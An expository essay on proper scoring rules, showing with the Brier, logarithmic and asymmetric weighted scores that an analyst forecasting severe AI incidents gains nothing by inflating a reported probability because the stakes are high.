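# Why high stakes should not change a probability forecast under a proper scoring rule

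## Beliefs, reports and stakes

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is, as a number from 0% to 100%. Statisticians grade forecasts with scoring rules, which are formulas that compare the number with what happened. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who wants a good grade does best to state the probability they believe. This is true whether the event is a light shower or a catastrophe, though people tend to resist the idea for catastrophes.

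After reviewing the evidence, an analyst of AI accidents believes that a severe AI incident has a 5% chance of happening this year, and is about to publish that figure. But if the incident happens after a 5% forecast, people will have had little reason to prepare, and some may die as a result. If nothing happens after a 20% forecast, people will have wasted some money and attention. The analyst considers publishing 20% because a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm.

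The premise is usually true, but the 20% does not follow from it. The analyst is conflating different things, and defining a term for each helps show why.

A *binary event* either happens or does not happen by a stated date. "A severe AI incident this year" is a binary event only if "severe" is defined, so suppose the analyst's institute defines it as causing at least 100 deaths. The analyst's *credence*, written p, is the probability the analyst actually gives the event on the evidence, here 0.05. The *report*, written r, is the probability the analyst states, which can differ from p. *Shading* is making the two differ on purpose, so an analyst with a credence of 5% who reports 20% is shading upwards. The *stakes* are how good or bad it is, for anyone, that the event happens or does not. They include any harm an incident would do to strangers or to the analyst, but not a reprimand for forecasting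 it badly, because that depends on the report as well as on the event.

A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty based on the report and the outcome, and lower is better. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the analyst reports 5%, the penalty is 0.9025 in a year with an incident and 0.0025 in a year without one. Shading the report up to 20% changes these penalties to 0.64 and 0.04, which is lower in a year with an incident but sixteen times as large in a year without one. The penalty doesn't depend on the death toll, so a 5% report receives 0.9025 whether the incident kills 100 people or a million.

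Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect no better score from any other report than from reporting their actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. (They treat scores as rewards to maximize rather than penalties to minimize.) The Brier score is strictly proper. Shalizi (2026), in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules*, sets an exercise that almost exactly matches the analyst's situation. A forecaster believes one probability but is tempted to announce another, and the student has to show that under a proper rule the forecaster's own expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the believed probability.

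### Four choices

With these terms in hand, the analyst's doubt breaks up into four separate choices.

One question is what a forecaster should believe about the chance of an incident. The relevant evidence includes past incidents, the state of the safeguards, and how widely companies are deploying the systems. On the ordinary view, the severity of an incident is not evidence that it will happen.

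Another question is what to report. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, an essay on weather forecasting, distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good. It has consistency if it matches the forecaster's own judgment, quality if it matches what then happens, and value if it benefits the people who use it to make decisions. If an analyst has a credence of 5% but reports 20%, the report lacks consistency whatever happens that year. The analyst hopes that overstating the probability will make the forecast more valuable to its users.

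The value of a forecast depends on what someone decides to do with it, and that person is usually not the forecaster. Suppose a hospital group can take a precaution that costs C and would spare it a loss of L if an incident happened. If the incident has probability p, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when p is greater than C/L, the group's *action threshold*. If the precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, the threshold is 10%, and a 5% chance of an incident is too low to justify it. If the loss would be $100 million instead, the threshold falls to 1%, and the group should take the precaution because the probability, still 5%, is now well above the threshold.

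In actual data, too, a model can rank high on quality and low on value. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) compares ten models' forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the American states for 3 January 2022. One model ranked second on a standard accuracy score. The researchers also divided a hypothetical 15,000 units of scarce medical supplies among the states according to each model's forecasts, and counted the need that a better division would have met. By that measure, the same model ranked third from last. It had come closer than a rival to the actual numbers in many states, but it was worse at judging which states would need more than others. A person who cares about decisions therefore has good reason to ask for more than accuracy, but the forecaster should not try to provide it by misreporting a probability.

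The remaining choice is what single figure to give for an uncertain quantity, such as the number of hospital beds a city will need next month. The analyst's instinct is sound here, and much of the instinct's appeal probably comes from cases like this.

### Why the confusion is natural

Suppose a hospital manager thinks that the number of beds needed next month is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200. Each bed costs one unit of money to provide, and each patient left without a bed costs L units. Gerding and colleagues give the textbook answer to such problems, which is to provide enough beds to meet the need with probability 1 − 1/L. If a missing bed costs 2 units, that probability is 50% and the manager should provide 150 beds. If a missing bed costs 10 units, the probability is 90% and the manager should provide 190. In that second case, providing 150 beds would cost 275 units on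 average, while providing 190 would cost 195.

Here the best single figure does rise when a shortage of beds is worse than a surplus. When a manager says "plan for 190", the figure is an instruction about how many beds to set up, so it is not a lie. Until someone says how bad each kind of error is, there may be no best figure. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that anyone who asks for a single number should either disclose in advance how they will penalise errors or name the feature of the forecaster's distribution they want, such as its mean. Otherwise, different forecasters will reasonably answer different questions.

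The same manager puts the probability that more than 190 people will need a bed at 10%, whether a missing bed costs 2 units or 10. That number already reflects the manager's uncertainty about the month. Caution enters afterwards, when the manager uses the probability to decide how many beds to provide. A manager who raised the 10% to 30% for safety, and then chose a number of beds to suit the high cost of a shortage, would be counting that cost twice.

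A probability is, in a sense, also a single figure for an uncertain quantity. Gneiting notes that the probability of a binary event equals the mean of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone may therefore object that this figure should shift with the costs, as the figure for beds did.

Suppose the reasoning about beds does apply to a binary event, with a cost of C for each unit provided and L for each unit short. If the event has a 5% chance, providing a fraction x of a unit has an expected cost of C × x + 0.05 × L × (1 − x). This is linear in x, so the lowest cost is at one end of the range. The best x is 0 if 0.05 is below C/L and 1 if it is above, so the calculation does not produce 20%. It produces the hospital group's decision again, whether or not to take the precaution. The reasoning about beds therefore gives a rule for acting on the 5% forecast but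 no reason to report a different probability.

Psychologists have found that people mix likelihood and severity in this way, and some think the habit is more reasonable than it looks. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed experiments in which people put numbers on phrases such as "slight chance". People who thought themselves equally prone to skin cancer and stomach upsets gave the phrase a higher number when it referred to cancer. Weber's explanation is that people treat the probability as unknown and guard against the more harmful mistake. A patient who underestimates a "slight chance" of cancer may skip a check-up that would have saved their life, while overestimating it would only lead to an unnecessary appointment. This seems a fair account of how people interpret a doctor's words, but an analyst reporting their own credence has no vague phrase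 to interpret.

Professionals also raise likelihoods for severe outcomes, even when they can report severity separately. Liefgreen, Jenkins, Osman and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, asked weather forecasters in Southeast Asia to place warnings on a grid with rows for likelihood and columns for severity. The forecasters read a description of an impact and a numerical range for its likelihood. In the main study, with 213 participants, they tended to choose a higher likelihood row for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same numerical likelihood. The effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not statistically detectable in Malaysia or the Philippines. Because the forecasters were choosing verbal categories such as "low" and "medium", which leave more room for interpretation than percentages, the result is only indirect evidence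 about people who publish numbers. Perhaps more tellingly, the researchers also showed participants two strategies side by side, one that raised likelihood for severity and one that did not. Between 17% and 32% in each country picked the one that raised it, and most rejected it, although many of them had just been following it some of the time.

The same habit can be official practice in government. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) described how agencies that regulate health risks deal with doubt by adopting assumptions that yield high estimates. If one set of assumptions implies 1 cancer case per 100,000 people and another implies 1 per 10,000, they wrote, most agencies would use the second even if it were much less likely to be accurate. The decision maker then receives a figure ten times higher and cannot tell from the figure alone how much of it reflects evidence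 and how much reflects prudence.

A similar argument appears in the debate over AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) list reasons why estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction might be too high. One reason involves the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives zero to an event that then occurs receives an infinite penalty. Given such lopsided penalties, they write, a forecaster who has only a range of estimates would rationally go with the higher end. The lopsidedness comes from the formula, not from how bad extinction would be, but the reasoning is the same as the analyst's, that a forecast should lean away from the worse mistake. In a footnote to the same sentence, however, they concede that a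 proper score gives the forecaster an incentive to report the mean of the range, which is below its top.

### The claim and its limit

A forecaster who faces a proper score and wants only a low expected penalty has no reason to shade the report because the event is grave. The score does not depend on how severe the event is, so the expected penalty is lowest when the report r equals the forecaster's probability p, whatever harm the incident would do. Publishing an inflated 20% could still do some good, since it might frighten a careless company into fixing something. But that benefit would come from influencing the company, and the analyst's expected score would be worse.

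The argument depends largely on the forecaster wanting only a good score. An employer who forgives false alarms but dismisses people over missed disasters adds a private penalty to the official one, and the combined penalty may not be proper. An analyst who sells safety audits, or who hopes to push a ministry into acting, also cares how readers act on the forecast. Someone who wavers between 2% and 10% first has to work out their credence. Some philosophers think that stakes affect what a person ought to believe; if they are right, the credence p may itself change with the stakes, and an honest report will change with it. Finally, a score can influence only a forecaster who expects somebody to compute it. This is easy enough to arrange for an incident this year but impossible for human extinction, so a forecaster needs other reasons to report honestly about extinction.

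## Why a proper score rewards reporting what one believes

Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade weather forecasts when Glenn Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, proposed the score now named after him. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he worried that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than what the weather will do. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but what they believed, and he thought he had found one for probability forecasts.

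His example was a set of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another, and so gives the same probability every time, does best by saying 30%. The average squared gap is then 0.21, while saying 20% every time gives 0.22. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he also counted the gap for "no rain".)

The analyst of AI accidents, by contrast, has a credence about a single year and no ten-year record to match. Border admits in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* to finding Brier's argument hard to follow, but the result can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

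### The Brier score

If the analyst reports r, the penalty will be (1 − r)² if an incident happens and r² if it does not. The analyst gives these cases probabilities p and 1 − p. Weighting each penalty by its probability gives the penalty the analyst should expect:

expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The analyst has already settled p by weighing the evidence, so only r is open to choice. The slope of the expected penalty as r changes is

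−2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r = 2(r − p)

This derivative is negative when r is below p, zero when r equals p, and positive when r is above p. The expected penalty therefore falls until the report r reaches the credence p and rises after that, so its only minimum is at r = p.

The two terms on the left show why the analyst should report 5% and no higher. Raising the report slightly lowers the penalty in a year with an incident, at a rate of 2(1 − r), and raises it in a quiet year, at a rate of 2r. At a report of 5% these rates are 1.9 and 0.1, so the reduction is 19 times the increase. The analyst also thinks a quiet year is 19 times as likely as an incident, so the two effects balance exactly. At a report of 20% the reduction is only four times the increase, which is too little to make up for a quiet year being 19 times as likely.

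The expected penalty simplifies to p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is the penalty an honest forecaster should expect because the event is uncertain. The second is the expected penalty added by reporting r instead of one's credence p. With a credence of 5%, the expected penalty is 0.0475 for reporting 5%, 0.05 for reporting 10% and 0.07 for reporting 20%.

The same totals appear over time if the analyst's credence is well founded, with an incident in one of twenty such years. An analyst who reports 5% every year receives a penalty of 0.9025 once and 0.0025 nineteen times, for a total of 0.95. One who reports 20% every year receives 0.64 once and 0.04 nineteen times, for a total of 1.40. The higher report does better by 0.2625 in the year of the incident but worse by 0.0375 in each of the other nineteen years, a total of 0.7125.

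The penalty for a small misstatement is low, however, because it depends on the square of the gap between the reported probability and the believed one. MacKay (2025) calculated how often a forecaster with such errors would still win by luck in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring that grew out of football prediction tournaments at the University of York. On evenly balanced questions, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. A Brier score therefore gives the analyst a reason to be honest, but a weak one when there are only a few questions.

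### The logarithmic score

In his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, the statistician I. J. Good looked for a fee that would encourage people to give accurate probability estimates. Border credits him with proving that a logarithmic score is strictly proper.

Under this score the penalty is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected penalty is

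−p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

Since the slope of ln r is 1/r, the slope of the expected penalty is

−p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (r − p) / (r(1 − r))

The denominator is positive for any report strictly between 0% and 100%, so the slope has the same sign as r − p, as it did for the Brier score. The expected penalty is again lowest at r = p.

For a credence of 5%, the two scores give these expected penalties:

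| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.215 |
| 20% | 0.0700 | 0.292 |

The logarithmic score penalizes understating the probability of a rare event more than overstating it by the same amount. For an analyst who believes 5%, reporting 1% adds about 0.041 to the expected penalty, while reporting 9% adds only 0.011. The analyst still has no reason to report more than 5%, because the expected penalty of 0.199 for an honest report already includes the penalty of about 3.0 in a year with an incident. Reporting 9% would reduce the penalty in such a year but raise the expected penalty overall.

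MacKay mentions that the logarithmic score also gives forecasts of independent events the same total penalty whether they are scored separately or together. If two unrelated incidents each have a 5% chance, the chance of both is 0.25%. If both happen, the logarithmic penalty for the joint forecast is about 6.0, the sum of the two separate penalties. This property helps explain the score's popularity among statisticians, though the case for honest reporting does not depend on it.

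### Adding the stakes

So far the analyst has cared only about the score. Now suppose that an incident would also cost the analyst, or the world, an amount L, measured in the same units as the score. This cost arrives with probability p, so the expected total under the Brier score becomes

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² + pL

The new term, pL, does not contain r. The slope is still 2(r − p), and the best report is still p.

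If L is 1, the expected total is 0.0975 for reporting 5% and 0.12 for reporting 20%. If L is one billion, the totals are 50,000,000.0475 and 50,000,000.07. The honest report of 5% is better by 0.0225 in both cases.

The analyst was nonetheless right that a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm. When L is one billion, a 5% report followed by an incident brings a total loss of just over a billion, while a 20% report followed by a quiet year brings a loss of 0.04. But the analyst chooses only the report, which does not change whether an incident occurs or how much harm it does. L therefore adds the same amount to the expected loss from reporting 5% as from reporting 20%, and it cancels when the two are compared.

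A quiet year may have stakes too, perhaps because the analyst's institute would lose its funding if nothing ever went wrong. If that loss is M, it adds a term (1 − p)M, which does not contain r either.

Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, states the point for decisions in general. When losses depend on an action and an outcome, the best action stays the same if every loss is multiplied by the same positive number and then increased by an amount that depends on the outcome but not on the action. Dawid calls the two problems equivalent. Here the action is the report and the added amount is the harm. MacKay applies the idea to pay for forecasting earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. An employer who wants to treat "event" and "no event" differently can add a payment that depends only on whether the event occurs, without changing the forecaster's best report.

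An institute may well want serious questions to count for more. Suppose it multiplies the analyst's scores by 1,000 for forecasts of severe AI incidents but not for forecasts of rain. The expected penalties for reporting 5%, 10% and 20% become 47.5, 50 and 70. The slope is now 2,000(r − p), which is steeper but still zero at r = p. An analyst facing the larger penalties might spend longer on the evidence and could end up with a different credence, but reporting that credence would still be best.

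### Paying in proportion to the probability

Paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened would be simpler, but it removes the incentive to report honestly. Under this scheme, someone who reports a 5% chance of an incident would receive 5 cents if there is one and 95 cents if there is not. This sounds fair because it pays the most to the people who were most confident of the right answer.

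To compare it with the other scores, count the shortfall from a full dollar as the penalty, which is 1 − r if the event happens and r if it does not. The expected penalty is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r

For a credence of 5%, the expected penalty is 0.05 + 0.9r. This rises with r, so the best report is 0%, with an expected penalty of 0.05. The honest report of 5% has an expected penalty of 0.095, nearly twice as much. *Proper Scoring Rules* includes an exercise for students to prove the general result, that the best report is 0% for any credence below 50% and 100% for any credence above it. At exactly 50%, every report does equally well.

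This scheme is flawed because an extra percentage point on the report always saves one cent if the event happens and costs one cent if it does not. A forecaster who expects to gain by moving the report towards the likelier outcome should therefore keep moving it until it reaches 0% or 100%. Under the Brier score, each further point in that direction saves less if the likelier outcome occurs and costs more if it does not.

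An improper scoring rule can badly distort forecasts of rare disasters. A forecaster who thought a catastrophe had a 0.1% chance and another who thought it had a 40% chance might both do best to report zero, and a reader could not tell them apart. Including the harm L would not help, because L cancels when the forecaster compares possible reports. This happens under any scoring rule, proper or not, as long as the report does not affect the harm. A proper rule is still needed to make the honest report the best one.

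### Why proper scores have curved edges

The Brier and logarithmic scores belong to a large family of proper scores. John McCarthy described the family without proof in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), Hendrickson and Buehler extended McCarthy's result to forecasts of continuous quantities. For binary events, a graph is enough to explain the result.

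We can graph the expected penalty for a fixed report against the forecaster's credence p, from 0 to 1. The graph is a straight line because the expected penalty is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the penalty if the event happens and the penalty if it doesn't, with weights p and 1 − p. Under the Brier score, the line for a 20% report rises from 0.04 at p = 0 to 0.64 at p = 1, and the line for a 5% report rises from 0.0025 to 0.9025. At a credence of 5%, the two lines have heights of 0.07 and 0.0475, the expected penalties calculated earlier.

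The lines for all possible reports together have a smooth, dome-shaped lower edge with height p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Each line touches the dome only where the credence equals that line's report, and lies above the dome everywhere else. A forecaster wants the lowest line at their own credence, which is the line for the honest report.

The construction also works backwards. Start with any smooth dome H, and draw the tangent line at the point above the report r. The heights of this line at the two edges of the graph are the penalties to charge. In symbols, with x equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and H′(r) standing for the slope of the dome at r,

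penalty = H(r) + H′(r)(x − r)

For the Brier dome, H(r) = r(1 − r) and the slope is 1 − 2r, so the formula gives (1 − r)² when x is 1 and r² when x is 0. The logarithmic score comes from a taller dome, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which information theorists call entropy.

A dome of this kind is concave, and the same curve turned upside down is convex. Gneiting and Raftery count scores as rewards, so they work with the convex version, whose tangent lines lie below the curve. They credit McCarthy and Savage with the result that, apart from technical conditions on infinite scores, a scoring rule is proper if and only if some convex function generates it in this way. One direction is easy to see from the graph, because the lowest edge of a set of straight lines never bulges downwards. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010) prove the other direction in a few lines in *Proper scoring rules with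 arbitrary value functions*, using the fact that a convex curve never dips below its tangents.

The rule is strictly proper when the curve has no straight stretches. Along a straight stretch, one line is lowest for a range of credences, so forecasters anywhere in that range can give the same report without worsening their expected score.

Suppose the hospital group, with its $1 million precaution and 10% action threshold, acts on the analyst's report, and the analyst's penalty is whatever the group ends up paying. With a credence of 5%, the analyst expects a penalty of $0.5 million (5% of the $10 million loss) from any report below 10% and $1 million from any report above it. No other report has a lower expected penalty than 5%, so the score is proper, but it isn't strictly proper because reporting 3% would do just as well. Dawid shows that every decision problem produces a proper score in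 this way. An analyst who bears exactly the group's losses, and trusts the group to set its threshold by those same losses, therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, even though the report affects what the group does.

Under proportional payment, by contrast, all the lines cross at one point, where the credence is 50%. The lines for 0% and 100% form the lowest edge, which is shaped like a tent, and the lines for all other reports touch it only at its peak. Adding stakes to any of these graphs raises every line by the same amount, pL, at each credence. This tilts the graph, but the line that was lowest at 5% is still lowest there.

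### The premises

Border notes that the theory assumes an expert who cares only about the expected score. The proof that a forecaster of grave events should report honestly requires six premises, any of which can fail.

1. The forecaster receives the score whichever way the event goes. If newspapers look up old forecasts only after a disaster, the penalty for a quiet year disappears from the calculation and the best report is 100%. If nobody can compute a score after the disaster, as with human extinction, the best report is 0%.

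2. The weight of the score does not depend on the outcome. Multiplying all penalties by 1,000 is harmless, but an employer who multiplies them only after an incident gives the analyst a reason to report more than 5%. (A score can still be harsher on one kind of error and remain proper, if its designer builds the difference into the formula correctly.)

3. A point of score is worth the same to the forecaster in both outcomes, and the forecaster is neutral to risk in it, caring about the average and not about the spread. A prize for first place breaks this premise. MacKay, leading a tournament with a few matches to go, entered more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones to protect the lead. Dislike of risk also breaks it, since a sufficiently cautious analyst who believes 75% may report 50% to secure a guaranteed payment, as Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules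 for Risk-Averse Agents*, show.

4. The report changes neither the event nor any decision the forecaster cares about. This premise is fragile when the stakes are large. If L is one billion, and reporting 20% instead of 5% would lower the chance of an incident by just one in ten billion, the expected harm falls by 0.1. That is more than four times the 0.0225 that the analyst loses in expected score.

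5. There is one credence to report. The formula needs a single p, and a forecaster who wavers between 2% and 10% has not yet supplied one.

6. The stakes have not altered that credence. The calculation starts from p, however the forecaster arrived at it. If dread of an incident has already raised the analyst's credence from 5% to 20%, a proper score will reward a report of 20%.

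## Scores that punish one error more than the other and remain proper

A forecaster has no reason to err on the high side just because a proper score is harsher on reports that are too low than on reports that are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned otherwise about the logarithmic score. A safety margin makes sense for someone who cannot help missing, such as a driver on a mountain road whose car may drift toward the edge. But an analyst with a credence of 5% can simply write down 5%, and shading that number would introduce an error deliberately.

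### What each error costs

Under the Brier score, reporting r instead of one's credence p adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty. Under the logarithmic score it adds

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

which is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. Some values for rare events:

| Credence | Report | Added penalty, Brier | Added penalty, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
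| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0039 |
| 2% | 3% | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.0004 | 0.0063 |

For a forecaster who believes 1%, reporting 10% adds about five times as much to the expected penalty as reporting 0.1% under the logarithmic score, and a hundred times as much under the Brier score. Both scores therefore look harsher on overestimates when errors are compared as ratios. But when errors are compared as differences, the logarithmic score looks harsher on underestimates. For a forecaster who believes 2%, reporting 1% adds twice as much to the expected penalty as reporting 3%.

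So the direction of the asymmetry depends on how one measures an error. A forecaster who moved the forecast towards the error with the smaller penalty would lower it after the first comparison and raise it after the second. Both changes would leave the forecaster worse off, since every number in the last two columns is greater than zero.

### A score as a sum of decisions

A score can punish one error more than the other and still be proper because a proper score can be read as the total loss to many imaginary users, each of whom acts on the forecast using their own action threshold. This reading follows from Schervish (1989). *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* developed a method of comparing forecasters that includes every proper score, and every simple choice between two actions, as a special case.

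The hospital group can spend $1 million on a precaution that would prevent a $10 million loss, so its threshold is 10%. If it takes the precaution and no incident happens, it has wasted $1 million. If it does nothing and an incident happens, it is $9 million worse off than if it had paid for the precaution. As fractions of the preventable loss, these mistakes cost 0.1 and 0.9. For a user with threshold c, they cost c and 1 − c, the form that Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) use in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*.

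Now give the users at each threshold a weight v(c), which says how much their mistakes count. A user takes the precaution if the report r is above c. If the event happens, the users who made a mistake are those with thresholds above r, who did nothing. If it does not happen, they are those with thresholds below r, who paid for nothing. Adding up their costs gives the two penalties:

penalty if the event happens = ∫ (1 − c) v(c) dc, from r to 1

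penalty if it does not = ∫ c v(c) dc, from 0 to r

A constant weight of 2 produces the Brier score, (1 − r)² and r². The weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which climbs without limit towards 0% and 100%, produces the logarithmic score. The slope of the expected penalty as r changes is

−p(1 − r)v(r) + (1 − p)r v(r) = v(r)(r − p)

A positive weight changes how steep this slope is but not its sign, so the best report is still p. If the weight is zero over some range of thresholds, the expected penalty is flat there, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

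Suppose the analyst, with a credence of 5%, considers reporting 20%. Only users with thresholds between 5% and 20% would change their decision, and given the analyst's credence, they should all expect to be worse off. A user with a threshold of 10% has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 from taking the precaution and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 from doing without. If the evaluator gives this user a thousand times the weight, the exaggeration does a thousand times the damage. The users with the most to fear from an incident, whose thresholds are 1% or lower, already take precautions at 5%, so raising the report does nothing more for them.

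Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, illustrate the general point with a system that decides whether to send a possibly faulty answer for human review. The true probability of a fault gives the lowest avoidable expense at every ratio of review cost to loss, so no group of users would do better with a different number.

The formulas also show that a lopsided score is proper only if, at every report r, the rate at which a higher report reduces the penalty for an event is (1 − r)/r times the rate at which it increases the penalty for a non-event. At 5% that ratio is 19 to 1. The designer can make both rates larger or smaller as long as they keep this ratio at every r. An outcome weight, which multiplies the penalty only when the event happens, breaks the ratio, so the score is no longer proper.

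### A deliberately lopsided score

An evaluator may care mostly about users with low thresholds, for whom a missed disaster is far worse than a false alarm. One simple choice of weight is then v(c) = 1/c, which gives a threshold of 1% fifty times the weight of a threshold of 50%. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) includes the resulting scoring rule among its examples, along with its mirror image for users who mostly fear false alarms.

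Putting 1/c into the two integrals gives a penalty of r − 1 − ln r if the event happens and r if it does not. A false alarm can never cost more than 1, even for a forecaster who was certain of disaster, while the penalty for a missed event has no upper limit. For the analyst with a credence of 5%, the figures are:

| Report | Penalty with an incident | Penalty without one | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
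| 2% | 2.93 | 0.02 | 0.166 |
| 5% | 2.05 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.165 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.230 |

The score punishes underestimates more than overestimates, since reporting three points too low adds slightly more to the expected penalty than reporting five points too high. Yet the best report is still 5%, and an analyst who moved to 20% because misses are penalized harshly would raise the expected penalty by half.

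Robert Winkler designed asymmetric proper scores to compare forecasters more fairly. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster should expect the largest penalty when the chance of rain is 50% and a small one when rain is rare, so a forecaster in a desert can score better than a more skilful colleague in a changeable climate. In *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994), Winkler developed a family of asymmetric scores and applied a quadratic one to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. That score moves the largest expected penalty from 50% to a baseline probability b, such as the local frequency of rain. *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* (2016) notes that Winkler meant the asymmetry to reflect the forecast a person would give if they knew nothing, not the costs of different mistakes.

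The quadratic version subtracts the Brier penalty for reporting the baseline b from the Brier penalty for the actual report. It then divides the difference by b² if the report is at or below b and by (1 − b)² if it is above. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting which questions a language model will answer correctly, uses the same formula with the sign reversed, so that higher scores are better.

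A low baseline makes the asymmetry extreme. If b is 2%, the formula in effect weights thresholds below 2% about 2,400 times as heavily as thresholds above it. For the analyst who believes 5%, reporting 1% adds about 1.75 to the expected penalty, while reporting 9% adds 0.0017. Both reports are off by four percentage points, but the first adds about a thousand times as much. The expected penalty is still lowest at 5%. Winkler proved that the adjusted score is strictly proper for any constant baseline if the original score is, according to *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021). The skill scores that forecasters more often use also measure improvement over a baseline, but they are not proper, according to *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012).

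### Letting the stakes choose the score

An evaluator's choice of strictly proper score matters even though all such scores have the same best report, because real forecasters make mistakes and the weights determine which mistakes are penalized heavily.

Suppose that incidents happen in 5% of years like this one. One forecaster always says 2% and another always says 10%. Compared with always saying 5%, the first adds 0.0009 to the expected penalty under the Brier score, and the second adds 0.0025. The first is also slightly better under the logarithmic score, adding 0.0163 against 0.0167. Under the lopsided score with weight 1/c, the second is better, adding 0.0153 against 0.0158. An evaluator who serves people with much to lose from an incident can reasonably choose the lopsided score and hire the second forecaster. Still, a third forecaster who believes the probability is 5% should not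 say 10%, because saying 5% has a lower expected penalty than either of the other forecasts under all three scores.

Stakes can help determine how much weight a proper score gives each decision threshold. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) considers someone who does not yet know which decisions will depend on a given credence. It argues that the right weight for a threshold is the chance of facing a decision with that threshold multiplied by how much would be at stake in it. For a house fire, the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance should get a lot of weight because it affects how much to pay for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million should get almost none because it affects hardly any decisions.

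If the hospital group's preventable loss rises to $100 million, the score's weights should reflect both the lower threshold of 1% and the tenfold higher stakes. A forecaster who reports 0.5% when the evidence supports 5% now leads the group to skip a $1 million precaution that would prevent $5 million in losses on average. A score built for the group should penalize that error heavily.

Most forecasts have more than one kind of user. Elliott and colleagues describe a coastal town where fishermen stay in port if the chance of a storm is above 25%, and restaurant owners send staff home only if it is above 75%. At a forecast of 30%, the boats stay in and the restaurants stay fully staffed. If the forecaster's statistical model is correct, fitting it with any strictly proper score will produce the same forecasts, given enough data. If the model is wrong, as models usually are, fitting it with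 one score rather than another may make it more accurate around 25% and less accurate around 75%. That choice of score favours the fishermen over the restaurant owners, and somebody has to decide whose mistakes matter more, because statistics cannot settle it.

### Scores built for particular decisions

Researchers have recently tried to make this choice explicit. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to examine 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers evaluated yes-or-no classifiers by accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. Accuracy in effect puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%, so it gives forecasts of 0.1% and 40% the same grade and is of little use for disasters.

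Flores and colleagues propose limiting the Brier and logarithmic scores to the range of thresholds that people might plausibly use. Their example is a drug to prevent breast cancer, which different authorities recommend when a patient's risk exceeds 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared four models that predict this risk, including one they had adjusted to work well around 2%. Over the full range of thresholds, the adjusted model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with a logarithmic penalty of 0.0123 against 0.0153. A clinic choosing by the ordinary Brier score would therefore have rejected the best model for deciding who should be offered the drug.

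The limited score treats every report above 3% as if it were 3%, so a forecaster who believes 10% could report 50% and get the same score. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Adding a small fraction of the ordinary Brier score would make it strictly proper, because every threshold would then have some weight.

Other proposals differ mainly in where they put the weight:

- *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies a family of weights to AI agents that estimate their chance of completing a task. An agent that overrates its chances may carry on when it should hand over to a person. Two adjustable parameters set which thresholds count most, and the score is strictly proper as long as every range of thresholds has some weight.
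- *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) adds a penalty for wrong classifications to the Brier score, and the combination can remain strictly proper.
- *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) develops a score for warnings that combine likelihood and severity, like those the Southeast Asian forecasters issued. On average it penalizes misses more than false alarms, while forecasters still do best by following the stated rules for choosing a warning level.

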